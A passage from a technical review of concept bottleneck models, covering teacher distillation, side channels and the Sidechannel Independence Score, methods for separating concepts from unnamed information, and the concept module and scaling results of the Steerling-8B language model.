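Here $L_{\text{label}}$ penalises wrong answers, $L_{\text{sparse}}$ encourages small or zero weights, and $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures the disagreement with the teacher. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms. The temperature $T$ softens the scores before the comparison. If the teacher scores three classes at 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become about 67%, 24% and 9%. These softer probabilities show which wrong classes the image resembles, which a correct label does not.

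The teacher is used only during training, and the finished model still predicts from the concept values alone. Distillation raised its accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, which closed about a third of the gap to the teacher. On Places365 it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, which closed only about an eighth of the gap to the teacher's 47.3%.

The limited gains from distillation make sense, because the teacher can improve how the task predictor weighs the concepts but can't add information to them. In the example with the circles and squares, the teacher could identify a particular circle as red, but the task predictor would still receive only "is a circle" and would learn to assign equal probability to red and blue.

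#### Is the comparison fair?

The main comparison is fair. The models with and without distillation used the same backbone (ResNet-50) and the same concepts, and Tapli and colleagues averaged each result over ten training runs. The teacher used that backbone too, so a stronger image network can't explain its lead. But a linear probe is only one layer on top of a fixed backbone, and a model trained end to end might widen the gap.

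Tapli and colleagues' comparison with earlier bottlenecks is much less fair. They report 54.6% on Places365 for their method and 43.7% for the label-free model, but their score comes from the Perception Encoder, a much stronger backbone than the label-free model's ResNet-50. With ResNet-50, their distilled model reached only 35.4%, eight points below the label-free model. The apparent 11-point lead therefore isn't evidence for their method. The ResNet-50 result doesn't show that distillation fails, however, since the label-free model had the linear shortcut.

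Smaller changes of backbone also affect accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that one bottleneck scored 68.3% on the birds with a ResNet-18 backbone and 70.8% with Inception, although it predicted the concepts about equally well with both. That difference is as large as the gap Koh and colleagues measured between their joint bottleneck and their end-to-end model.

The gap also depends on which vision-language model supplies the concept scores. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet100, Tapli and colleagues' method came within 1.2 points of the probe using scores from SigLIP, and within 5.7 points using scores from SAIL. They also measured how sharply a few concepts stood out for each image. With SAIL, concepts stood out much more sharply when they came from the relevant list than from the Roman law list, but with SigLIP the two lists gave almost the same result. SigLIP's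 scores may therefore carry general information about the image under the concepts' names, so its smaller gap isn't necessarily better. Tapli and colleagues say that researchers still need to check the method's distilled models for such leakage.

Some recent bottlenecks beat the linear probe. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports this on the bird dataset, with 89.1% accuracy, and on both CIFAR datasets. Its model also beat a probe with a lightly adjusted backbone. These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, which compares a bottleneck with the best possible use of the image. A probe can fall well short of that, so beating one doesn't show that the concepts lose nothing.

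### Letting the network supply the concepts

Tapli and colleagues start with a list of concepts and try to reduce the accuracy lost by using it. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the concepts according to what the network needs and names them afterwards. It begins with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each of the backbone's internal states as a combination of a few unnamed patterns from a pool of thousands.

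AnyBottle then uses an opaque teacher to guide the selection. In each round, it finds the images on which the chosen patterns explain the teacher's output worst. It looks for regions in them that the teacher uses and the bottleneck doesn't, and adds the pattern from those regions that best explains the remaining difference. In one run, the eleventh round added a pattern for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

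Across six image datasets, the bottleneck averaged 0.4 points below its teacher, using about 145 concepts. With patterns chosen at random, it lost 2.1 points and needed 231 concepts. The table compares these results with those of Tapli and colleagues' distilled models. Each unconstrained model uses the same backbone as the bottleneck beside it, and all scores are percentages.

| How the concepts arose | Dataset | Concepts | Bottleneck | Unconstrained model |
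|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 wrote the list | ImageNet100 | 4,751 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3 wrote the list | Places365 | Full GPT-3 list | 35.4 | 47.3 |
| Chosen first, named later | Six image datasets, average | 145 | 0.4 points lower | Reference |
| Chosen first, named later | AG News (topics of news articles) | 94 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| Chosen first, named later | PubMed (roles of sentences in medical abstracts) | 100 | 76.0 | 76.1 |

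The datasets differ, so the table can't show exactly how much the change of method improves accuracy. Still, the results are consistent with a fixed list losing accuracy mainly because of what it omits. About a hundred variables are often enough when they can be selected from almost anything the network has learned.

The small gap is harder to interpret because the two methods start from different features. Koh and colleagues began with features that radiologists already used, so their gap measured the accuracy lost by relying on human concepts. AnyBottle begins with the network's own patterns, so its gap measures the accuracy lost by using only a few of them. People still have to work out what each pattern means. An automated agent proposes names after testing each pattern on altered images, but Stammer and colleagues say that a person should check them. They also warn that a pattern is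 selected because it reduces disagreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the bottleneck will copy it.

Checking a few dozen concept names is practical, but harder tasks require more concepts. On a dataset of seven types of skin lesion, AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy and more than 270 to reach 98%. A dermatologist would have to check all of those names to use the model at close to its full accuracy.

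## Side channels that restore accuracy, and what they give up

A designer who can't list every concept a task needs can keep a short list and add a side channel to carry the missing information. In the circles-and-squares example, the single concept "is a circle" limited the model to 50% accuracy. One extra unlabelled bit can carry the colour, which raises the limit to 100%.

Suppose someone then fixes that bit at the value it normally has for red shapes. The model can still tell circles from squares, but it labels every shape as red, so its labels match its normal ones only for the red half of the images. The side channel recovered all the lost accuracy, but the named concept still explains only the shape.

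### What the side channel carries

In the simplest design, the concept residual model, a network computes a list of unnamed numbers from the image. A second network predicts the label from those numbers and the concept values. The unnamed numbers can encode anything, including the label itself.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, argued that unnamed numbers of this kind make a model respond less to corrections. They attached the extra information to the concepts instead. For each concept, their model computes two lists of numbers from the image, $c^+$ for when the concept is present and $c^-$ for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

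$$\hat{p}\,c^{+} + (1-\hat{p})\,c^{-}.$$

For example, suppose the concept "has black wings" has $c^+ = (0.8, 0.1)$, $c^- = (0, 0.5)$ and $\hat{p} = 0.1$. The task predictor receives (0.08, 0.46). If an expert sets $\hat{p}$ to 1 because the wings are black, the task predictor receives (0.8, 0.1) instead. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly replaced some predicted probabilities with the true values during training so that the model would respond to such changes.

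They report that accuracy matches or beats that of ordinary networks, and that corrections improve it more than in standard bottleneck models. But $c^+$ varies from image to image, so two birds that both certainly have black wings can produce different numbers. The difference can carry information about the species that is unrelated to wing colour. Debot and Marra therefore count these lists as a side channel.

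A hybrid post-hoc model keeps the two paths further apart. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a design in which designers finish training a readable rule over the concepts, then add a side channel to correct its errors, much as in the isolated version of the Standard Interpretable Model. Dropping the side channel's score shows how well the concepts do alone. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested this design on datasets where the plain version had responded poorly to corrections. The added score improved accuracy slightly and didn't significantly change how much corrections helped.

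In a rule-selecting model, the side channel determines which rule the model applies. The Concept Memory Reasoner, which Debot and Marra helped develop, learns a set of logic rules, and a network picks one for each input. Suppose one rule approves a loan if the applicant's income is high, and another approves it if the applicant has never defaulted. An applicant with a high income and a past default passes the first rule and fails the second, so the network's choice of rule decides the outcome. The applicant can read that rule but can't find out why the network picked it.

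A related design, the Deep Concept Reasoner, writes a new rule for every input. Debot and Marra imagine a case where five concepts are all true and the rule outputs "yes" if all five are true. A rule that required only the first concept would give the same result, as would a rule that always output "yes". With that last rule, the network's choice of rule alone determines the label, although its output still looks like logic.

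Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added unnamed yes-or-no concepts to the named ones. They wanted to keep the named values strictly yes or no, because finer-grained values can pick up extra information about the label during training. The unnamed concepts give that information a separate path, so the named values no longer have to carry it, though *Clarity* (2026) notes that this makes the model a partial black box.

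Havasi and colleagues let the user turn the side channel on or off for each prediction. When it is off, a small network estimates the unnamed values from the named ones. They recommend leaving the side channel on when accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is enough, and turning it off when the operator must know every concept behind the label.

### Measuring how much a model uses it

Debot and Marra showed that all these designs are versions of one model with three parts. A concept predictor turns the input $x$ into concepts $c$, a side-channel predictor turns it into unnamed information $z$, and a task predictor combines the two into a label $y$:

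$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z} p(c\mid x)\;p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid c,z).$$

Only the middle factor, $p(z\mid x)$, lets unnamed information about the input reach the label. Debot and Marra's "bottleneck mode" replaces this factor with a fixed distribution $p(z)$, so the label can depend on the input only through the concepts. They obtain $p(z)$ by averaging over the training data or by learning it during training.

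The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the model predicts the same label in both modes. The model with the circles and squares scores 50%.

A measured SIS is an estimate from a limited test set. Debot and Marra give the example of an SIS of 60% on 1,000 inputs, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow for the bound they cite, Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of

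$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.043.$$

The interval should therefore run from about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points would require about 4,600 inputs. The slip matters to anyone who wants to certify a minimum SIS from a small test set, but it doesn't affect the paper's experiments.

The score also limits how much accuracy a side channel can add. The two modes can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different labels, so

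$$\text{accuracy gained} \le 1-\text{SIS}.$$

A side channel that restores the 24 points of accuracy lost with nine animal concepts has to change at least 24% of the labels, while one that restores three points needs to change only 3%. When the gap is small, a side channel that changes no more labels than necessary could therefore let the concepts determine nearly all of them.

However, a high SIS can be misleading because the two modes can agree by chance. In bottleneck mode, the model above labels red circles correctly only because someone fixed the bit at "red". Or suppose 80% of the faces in a dataset are young, and a highly accurate model predicts age entirely through its side channel. If bottleneck mode always answers "young", the SIS is about 80% even though the concepts have no effect on the answer. A fair baseline for the SIS is the score such a model would get.

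The SIS also doesn't measure what information the concept values themselves carry. The label-free bottlenecks that Tapli and colleagues trained on words from Roman law would score 100%, because they have no side channel to turn off. Debot and Marra reduced this problem in their experiments by rounding every concept to yes or no.

Havasi and colleagues had proposed a different measure, the completeness score. It divides the information that the concepts give about the label by the information that the concepts and the input give together:

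$$\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}.$$

For the circles and squares, the score is one bit divided by two, or 0.5. Debot and Marra object that the score measures the information in the concepts, but a model may ignore the concepts and get the same information through its side channel.

### When the rule is too weak

A side channel can be necessary even when no concept is missing. In Debot and Marra's example, the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true, a relationship called XOR (exclusive or). Suppose the task predictor outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of the concepts, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and an added constant $b$, is above zero. Getting the single-concept cases right requires $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$, and outputting "no" when neither concept is true requires $b\le 0$. Together these conditions make $w_1+w_2+b$ positive, so the predictor wrongly outputs "yes" when both concepts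 are true, and no choice of weights gets all four combinations right.

Two unnamed values solve the problem. The value $z_1$ is 1 when only the first concept is true, and $z_2$ is 1 when only the second is true.

| First concept | Second concept | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1+z_2$ | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
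| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The task predictor can now add $z_1$ and $z_2$ and ignore the concepts. The completeness score is 1 because the two concepts fully determine the label. But if the four combinations are equally common, the predictor gives the same answer for all of them once $z_1$ and $z_2$ are fixed, so the SIS is 50%. The model needs a better rule rather than more concepts, and people can read the rule "exactly one of the two is true".

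Debot and Marra found the same problem on MNIST-Addition, a task in which a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The concepts are the digits, so they contain everything the label depends on. The models gave a separate yes-or-no answer for each possible sum. For the sum 9, the correct answer is "yes" for a 4 followed by a 5 or a 5 followed by a 4, but "no" for two 4s or two 5s. This is XOR again, and a weighted sum of the digit concepts can't express it.

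Models whose bottleneck mode was limited to such sums either were very accurate but barely used the concepts, or relied on the concepts fully and were very inaccurate. The Concept Memory Reasoner should have done better, since several rules together can express XOR, but it failed to learn suitable ones. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree, both its accuracy and its SIS came close to 100%. Accuracy and readable reasoning were therefore both possible in this case, and the obstacle was the method for learning rules.

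### Training a model to use it less

More surprisingly, models also used the side channel when they didn't need it. In these tests, concept residual models and concept embedding models have a neural network as their task predictor, so they could have computed the sum from the digits alone. They still had a low SIS when Debot and Marra trained them only for accuracy, because that training rewards a correct label whether the information comes through the concepts or the side channel.

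Their remedy is a penalty for disagreement between the two modes. For each example, training maximises

$$\log p(y\mid c,x)+\alpha\log p(c\mid x)-\beta\,D\big(p(y\mid c,x),\,p(\bar{y}\mid c,x)\big).$$

The first two terms reward correct labels and correct concepts. In the third, $\bar{y}$ is the label in bottleneck mode and $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. If the model gives a face a 90% chance of being young in normal use and 60% in bottleneck mode, one common choice of $D$ equals 0.3. Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty for each such difference, so the designer can choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher SIS.

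With the penalty, the neural models reached high accuracy on MNIST-Addition without relying on the side channel. Debot and Marra also tested CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs where the listed concepts don't fully determine the labels. The models used concepts such as blond hair or a beard to predict whether the annotators had marked a face as male, young or attractive. Models trained only for accuracy again had a low SIS. The penalty raised it substantially and made the models respond more to corrected concepts.

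Two earlier methods for encouraging the use of concepts helped less. One turns off the side channel at random during training. The other trains the concept part on its own loss, as in the isolated version of the Standard Interpretable Model. The second method raised the SIS only slightly, since the side channel can still override the concepts.

The accuracy lost to the penalty can be very small. On CelebA, the most accurate model with a weighted sum as its task predictor scored 84.75% when trained with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting youth belonged to unnamed values, whereas with it the largest belonged to concepts such as gray hair.

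The weights are only a rough guide, because the unnamed values can be on a different scale from concepts that are always 0 or 1, so a small weight on a large value can still decide the label. The experiments cover just two image datasets, but they undermine the assumption that a model uses its side channel only for what the concepts lack. Much of the side channel's use was avoidable, so the low SIS of a model trained for accuracy is a poor measure of what accuracy requires.

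### Keeping the two paths separate

Before anyone proposed the SIS, researchers had tried to stop the side channel from repeating information the concepts already carry. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of doing this. The first penalises correlations between concept values and side-channel values. The second, called whitening, transforms all the values so that they are nearly uncorrelated. The third minimises mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are fully independent. In this third method, a helper network learns to predict the side channel from the concepts, and the main training loss rises when it succeeds.

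They then altered the finished models in three ways: replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, replacing them with those of another randomly chosen image, or leaving the concepts alone and randomising the side channel. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a strict bottleneck, a plain side channel and the version with minimal mutual information. In CIFAR-100, the concepts are 20 broad groups, each containing five of the 100 classes.

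| Dataset | Model | Unaltered | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Strict bottleneck | 75 | 99 | 2 | None |
| Birds | Plain side channel | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Birds | Minimal mutual information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| Knee x-rays | Strict bottleneck | 69 | 96 | 39 | None |
| Knee x-rays | Plain side channel | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| Knee x-rays | Minimal mutual information | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |
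| CIFAR-100 | Strict bottleneck | 11 | 20 | 1 | None |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain side channel | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Minimal mutual information | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

On the knee x-rays, the plain side channel added three points of accuracy when nobody intervened. But when someone supplied the true value of every concept, the strict bottleneck graded 96% of knees correctly and the model with the side channel only 78%. A radiologist who intends to correct the model would be better off without the side channel.

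The bird results show why a test with corrections isn't enough. With true concepts, the plain model's accuracy rose from 79% to 93%, which makes it look responsive. But when the researchers gave it the concepts of a different bird, it was still right 75% of the time. Whitening did slightly better with true concepts, at 96%, and still scored 60% with the wrong ones. Minimising mutual information reduced accuracy with the wrong concepts to 19%, but also lowered accuracy in normal use by three points.

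CIFAR-100 is the best case for separating the paths. Knowing the group narrows the answer to five classes, so the side channel only has to indicate which of the five it is. With minimal mutual information, the model needed both paths, as its designers intended. It kept all the accuracy of the plain version, gained the most when given true concepts and failed almost completely when given wrong ones.

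Debot and Marra argue that separating the side channel from the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for a label to depend only on the concepts. Colour and shape are independent in the example with the circles and squares, so the two paths are completely separate, yet half of the labels change when the side channel is fixed. Conversely, a task predictor that ignores the side channel is fully interpretable in their sense, even if the side channel repeats every concept.

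Separation can also be harmful. If the concepts already contain everything relevant to the task, a rule-selecting model can use only that information to choose a suitable rule, so a choice made independently of the concepts would be effectively random. Separation is therefore useful when a side channel is meant to supply a missing fact, but not when it is meant to select a rule.

Marcou and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in October 2026. They worried that after someone corrects a concept, the side channel still holds information based on the original mistake. Their model therefore learns how the unnamed values vary with the concepts and updates them after each correction. With one concept $c$ and one unnamed value $r$, the expected value of $r$ after the correction is

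$$\mu_r+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(r,c)}{\operatorname{var}(c)}\,(c_{\text{corrected}}-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_c$ are the model's original estimates. If an expert corrects the score for black wings from −1 to 3, with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the unnamed value rises by 2. A second term in the training loss penalises wrong labels after all the concepts have been set to their true values, so that corrections continue to affect the predicted label.

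On the short list of 22 bird concepts, this model scored 68.2%, compared with 47.9% for the strict bottleneck and 64.8% for a concept embedding model. On the nine animal concepts, it scored 91.8%, less than a percentage point below the end-to-end model. Its accuracy passed 90% once all 22 bird concepts were correct, so the model still responded to the concepts. A weighted sum of the true concepts alone achieves 84.9%, so the side channel was also adding information.

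Marcou and colleagues also increased the number of unnamed values from 20 to 500. Correcting concepts then made almost no difference to the label without the extra training loss, but when they included it, the larger model responded to corrections about as well as the smaller one. They adapted this loss from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which argues that extra information can be harmless if corrections still work.

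Whether the side channel is harmless depends on what people need from the model. A model can respond well to corrections and still rely on unnamed values for many of its labels. If turning off the animal model's side channel reduced its accuracy to that of the strict bottleneck, at least 23.6% of its labels would change. The method also needs much more computation as the lists of concepts and unnamed values grow, because the model has to learn how every pair of values varies together. With 22 concepts, going from 20 to 500 unnamed values increases the number of variances and covariances from 903 to 136,503.

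### When the constraint remains usable

If the named concepts already determine the label and the task predictor can combine them, a side channel is hard to justify. The knee results show how much it can weaken corrections for a small gain in accuracy. When concepts are missing, a strict bottleneck may be too inaccurate to use, as with the 11% accuracy on CIFAR-100. It then matters in practice whether people can tell which labels the concepts account for.

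Bottleneck mode can be used to check this for each case. A hospital could run the knee model in both modes and show the radiologist whether the grades agree. With an SIS of 95%, the grades would differ for about 50 of every 1,000 x-rays, and she would know that the ten named values don't explain those grades. When the grades agree, it could still be a coincidence. If she corrects a concept, the software can run both modes again.

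The average SIS can't replace this check, because the 50 disputed x-rays may include most of the severe cases. A hospital would have to look at the score separately for each grade and test whether the model fails when given the wrong concepts. If a side channel passes these tests, the concepts constrain the label in most cases, and the radiologist can clearly see where they stop doing so. If the model doesn't work reasonably well in bottleneck mode, she has only a list of concepts beside a label that may not depend on them.

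This arrangement answers only part of the bitter lesson objection. Suppose a fixed list of concepts allows at most 76% accuracy in bottleneck mode, about what a weighted sum of the nine true animal concepts achieves. To match an end-to-end model that scores 80%, the constrained model needs a side channel that changes at least 4% of its labels. If the end-to-end model improves to 92%, the minimum rises to 16%, and at 99% it is 23%. The constrained model can still match the end-to-end model's accuracy, but its concepts account for fewer and fewer of the labels.

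Designers can slow this decline by adding concepts or better rules. They are less likely to stop it in open-ended tasks such as writing text, where no list of concepts is complete. When Madsen and colleagues removed the last unnamed channel from a version of their language model, its performance fell so much that they kept the channel.

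## Whether the cost grows with model size

Testing whether a constraint's overhead grows with model size requires constrained and ordinary models of several sizes, trained on the same data. Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, has trained such language models. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described interpretability as a "fixed tax", a small constant overhead that leaves the benefits of scale intact. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues repeated the claim with more detailed experiments.

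The company has an interest in the answer because it serves Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity, but it has released the model's weights, so outsiders can check many of its results. The experiments suggest that a language model still trains well with a concept module attached. They are much weaker evidence that a list of human-named concepts can keep up as the network grows, because in Steerling-8B the network's full internal state still reaches the output.

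### The concept module

An ordinary language model turns text into a hidden state, a list of numbers for each position (4,096 of them in a model of Steerling-8B's size). A final layer turns the hidden state into a score for every possible token. The concept module sits between the two and splits the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The known part, $\hat{k}$, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. A small network estimates from $h$ how likely each concept is to apply at that position. Each concept has a learned direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and the module adds up these directions weighted by the estimates. The unknown part, $\hat{u}$, works the same way but uses 101,196 concepts that have no labels during training. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains.

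The final layer only takes weighted sums, so each token's score splits into the same three parts. For example, a score of 6 for the word "kidney" might consist of 2 from known concepts, 3 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual.

The labels come from an automated system called Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million chunks of text. Guide Labs grouped these tags into its library of concepts, then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training data. Earlier concept models for text needed far shorter lists of concepts. Sun and colleagues (2025), cited by Madsen and colleagues, used ChatGPT to define concepts for a few classification tasks, such as sorting news stories into world, sport, business and technology. A general language model also has to handle code, mathematics and scientific papers.

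The scaling comparison leaves out the computation used for labelling, but the amount is small. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, labelling the 1.24 trillion tokens of pretraining data took about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 2% of the computation used to train Steerling-8B.

Training combines four losses.

1. The language-modelling loss rewards correct tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one.
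2. The concept loss compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not where, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once. If the model gives a concept a 50% chance at each of two tokens, the probability for the pair is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 75%.
3. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the correct known concepts.
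4. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown part doesn't repeat what the labels already cover.

During pretraining, the last two losses adjusted only the part of the module that handles unknown concepts. The main network learned from the first two, so for it the concepts were largely an extra prediction task. Two other features of training pushed the network to use the concepts. Early in training, the module often replaced its own concept estimates with the correct labels. It also randomly dropped the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later, so that the final layer couldn't rely on it completely.

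### What the residual does

The module computes the residual by subtraction, as $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h.$$

Madsen and colleagues state in an appendix that, with the residual on, the final layer receives exactly the hidden state it would have received without the module. The sum would be exact even if the concept estimates were random. They warn that a dominant residual would leave the split algebraically exact but uninformative in practice.

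So in normal use, Steerling-8B isn't a strict bottleneck. It is closer to the knee model that predicts concepts and a grade side by side from the same image, although its training ties the concepts to the output more closely than the knee model's does.

The subtraction also affects editing. Suppose someone turns off a concept that adds 2 to the score for "kidney". If the software then recomputes the residual, the residual's share rises by 2 and the score stays the same. The edit works only if the residual keeps its old value or the change happens earlier in the network. Guide Labs strengthens a concept by adding the concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers, which avoids the problem.

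Removing the residual would force everything through the concepts, though most of them would still be unlabelled. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 with the residual. Guessing scores 0.25, so the change removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The model's loss on new text was also worse throughout training.

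They kept the residual partly because they didn't know how this cost would compound at larger scale, which is what the bitter lesson objection is about. The most direct test would compare models without a residual at several sizes, but the main scaling results come from models that have one.

In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues described a design with no residual and reported that its learning curves almost overlapped with those of ordinary models at three sizes. This is hard to reconcile with the later result. Compression may explain the difference. The later design stores the unknown concepts in a compressed form, so $\hat{u}$ can vary in only 256 independent directions, while the hidden state of the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 2,304 dimensions. This leaves much more for the residual to carry. Madsen and colleagues found that the compression made the model rely more on its residual.

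A third result looks better for Guide Labs. *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that switching off the residual in the finished model only slightly affected performance on several benchmarks. The model had been trained to some extent to work without the residual, and a larger model may also depend on it less. But multiple-choice tests like HellaSwag only require the model to rank a few answers, so the fluency of the text it writes could suffer more.

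The unknown concepts also stayed on in that test. Measuring what the human-named concepts can do alone would require switching off both $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$. In Barbiero and colleagues' much smaller language models, a strict bottleneck of named concepts raised perplexity more than tenfold.

### How much comes from named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the model's reliance on the module with a figure they call concept contribution. If the known, unknown and residual parts add $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ to a token's score, it is

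$$1 - \frac{|s_3|}{|s_1| + |s_2| + |s_3|}.$$

Steerling-8B's concept contribution averages 0.876. The formula subtracts only the residual's share and counts known and unknown concepts alike, so a high value doesn't mean that people have labelled most of what determines the output. If a token's score consists of 1 from known concepts, 6 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual, its concept contribution is $7/8$, or 0.875, though known concepts supply only an eighth of the score. The result would be the same with 6 from known concepts and 1 from unknown ones. A value of 0.876 is therefore compatible with almost any known share from zero to 87.6%.

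There is some reason to expect a large unknown share, since the reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to absorb whatever the labels miss. The unknown concepts still have meaning, though. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names them after training, based on the words each one makes more likely. One raises the scores of British spellings, and another raises the scores of the word "you" in six languages. Most unknown concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model, and most known ones scored between 0.35 and 0.45, but a language model rated the two groups about equally clear.

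AnyBottle's concepts were also named afterwards, but it needed only about a hundred per task. Here an outsider would have to check more than 100,000 concepts.

Concept contribution can mislead even if every unknown concept has a good name. The formula ignores signs, so parts that cancel out still count in full. If the known concepts add 4 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is $8/9$, or 0.89, even though the concepts cancel out and the total score of 1 equals the amount the residual added.

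The model also chooses tokens by comparing their scores. Suppose "rose" gets 1, 6 and 1 from the three parts, and "fell" gets 1, 6 and 0.5. The concepts contribute most of both scores, but only the residual's contribution differs. A measure like the Sidechannel Independence Score, with both the unknown concepts and the residual turned off, would show how often the named concepts determine the choice.

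### The scaling sweep

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: autoregressive models (which predict the next token) and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each family, they set four computation budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, training the smaller ones on more text. This let them estimate the best model size and the lowest loss for each budget. They then fitted a power law in which the lowest loss is proportional to $C^{\alpha_L}$, where $C$ is computation. A more negative exponent means that the loss falls faster as computation increases.

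The sweep's listed budgets cover less than the three orders of magnitude of computation that the paper reports. They run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for the ordinary families, a 17-fold range, and from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ for the concept families, a 31-fold range. Any claim about the gap beyond $10^{20}$ operations is extrapolation, because the ordinary families stop there.

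The table gives the fitted values with 90% intervals in brackets. The size exponent describes how fast the best model size grows with computation. The loss floor is the estimated loss with unlimited parameters and data. Losses are comparable only within each pair.

| Family | Loss exponent | Size exponent | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
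| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

#### Is the offset fixed?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed offset, so interpretability isn't a growing cost. But a fixed shift in an exponent isn't a fixed cost. The ratio of the two losses is proportional to

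$$C^{\,\alpha_{\text{concept}} - \alpha_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

which stays constant only if the exponents are equal. Ismail and colleagues had reported nearly parallel lines for ordinary and concept models, but in the later sweep the intervals for the loss exponents don't overlap in either pair. For the autoregressive models, the ratio falls by about 2.3% with every tenfold increase in computation. For the diffusion models, it falls by about 4.3%. A shift of 0.01 in the other direction would have been a compounding penalty, raising the ratio by about 7% over a thousandfold increase.

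Taken literally, this result makes the implausible long-run prediction that the concept models will eventually overtake the ordinary ones, which would be better for constraints than a fixed penalty. The concept models' lower loss floors imply the same. But with the residual on, a concept model computes its output as an ordinary model would, so it has no obvious advantage that could keep growing with scale.

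Madsen and colleagues offer a better explanation. They used the same library of concepts for every model size, which handicaps the smallest models. The smallest backbone (the network without the module) has 9.2 million parameters, and the module adds about 74 million. By their formula for computation per token, the module accounts for about two-thirds of the combined model's computation, so with the same amount of computation the model trains on about a third as much text as an ordinary one. With a backbone of 5.7 billion parameters, the module accounts for about 4%.

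The concept models therefore start far behind and catch up as the module's share shrinks, which makes their curves steeper even if the constraint itself hurts performance equally at every size. The shrinking share could also hide harm from the constraint that slowly grows with size, because the sweep shows only the net effect of the two. A useful control would be to give the ordinary models a module of equal size with no concept labels.

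The fits also depend on the training procedure. In the diffusion family with concepts, the size exponent was 0.574 before a final training phase and 0.686 after it. During that phase, the learning rate falls and the model switches to its own concept estimates. The change in the exponent is about twice the difference between the exponents of the ordinary and concept diffusion families.

### From the small models to Steerling-8B

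Steerling-8B took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train, almost 250 times the largest budget in the sweep. To forecast its loss, Madsen and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor,

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}},$$

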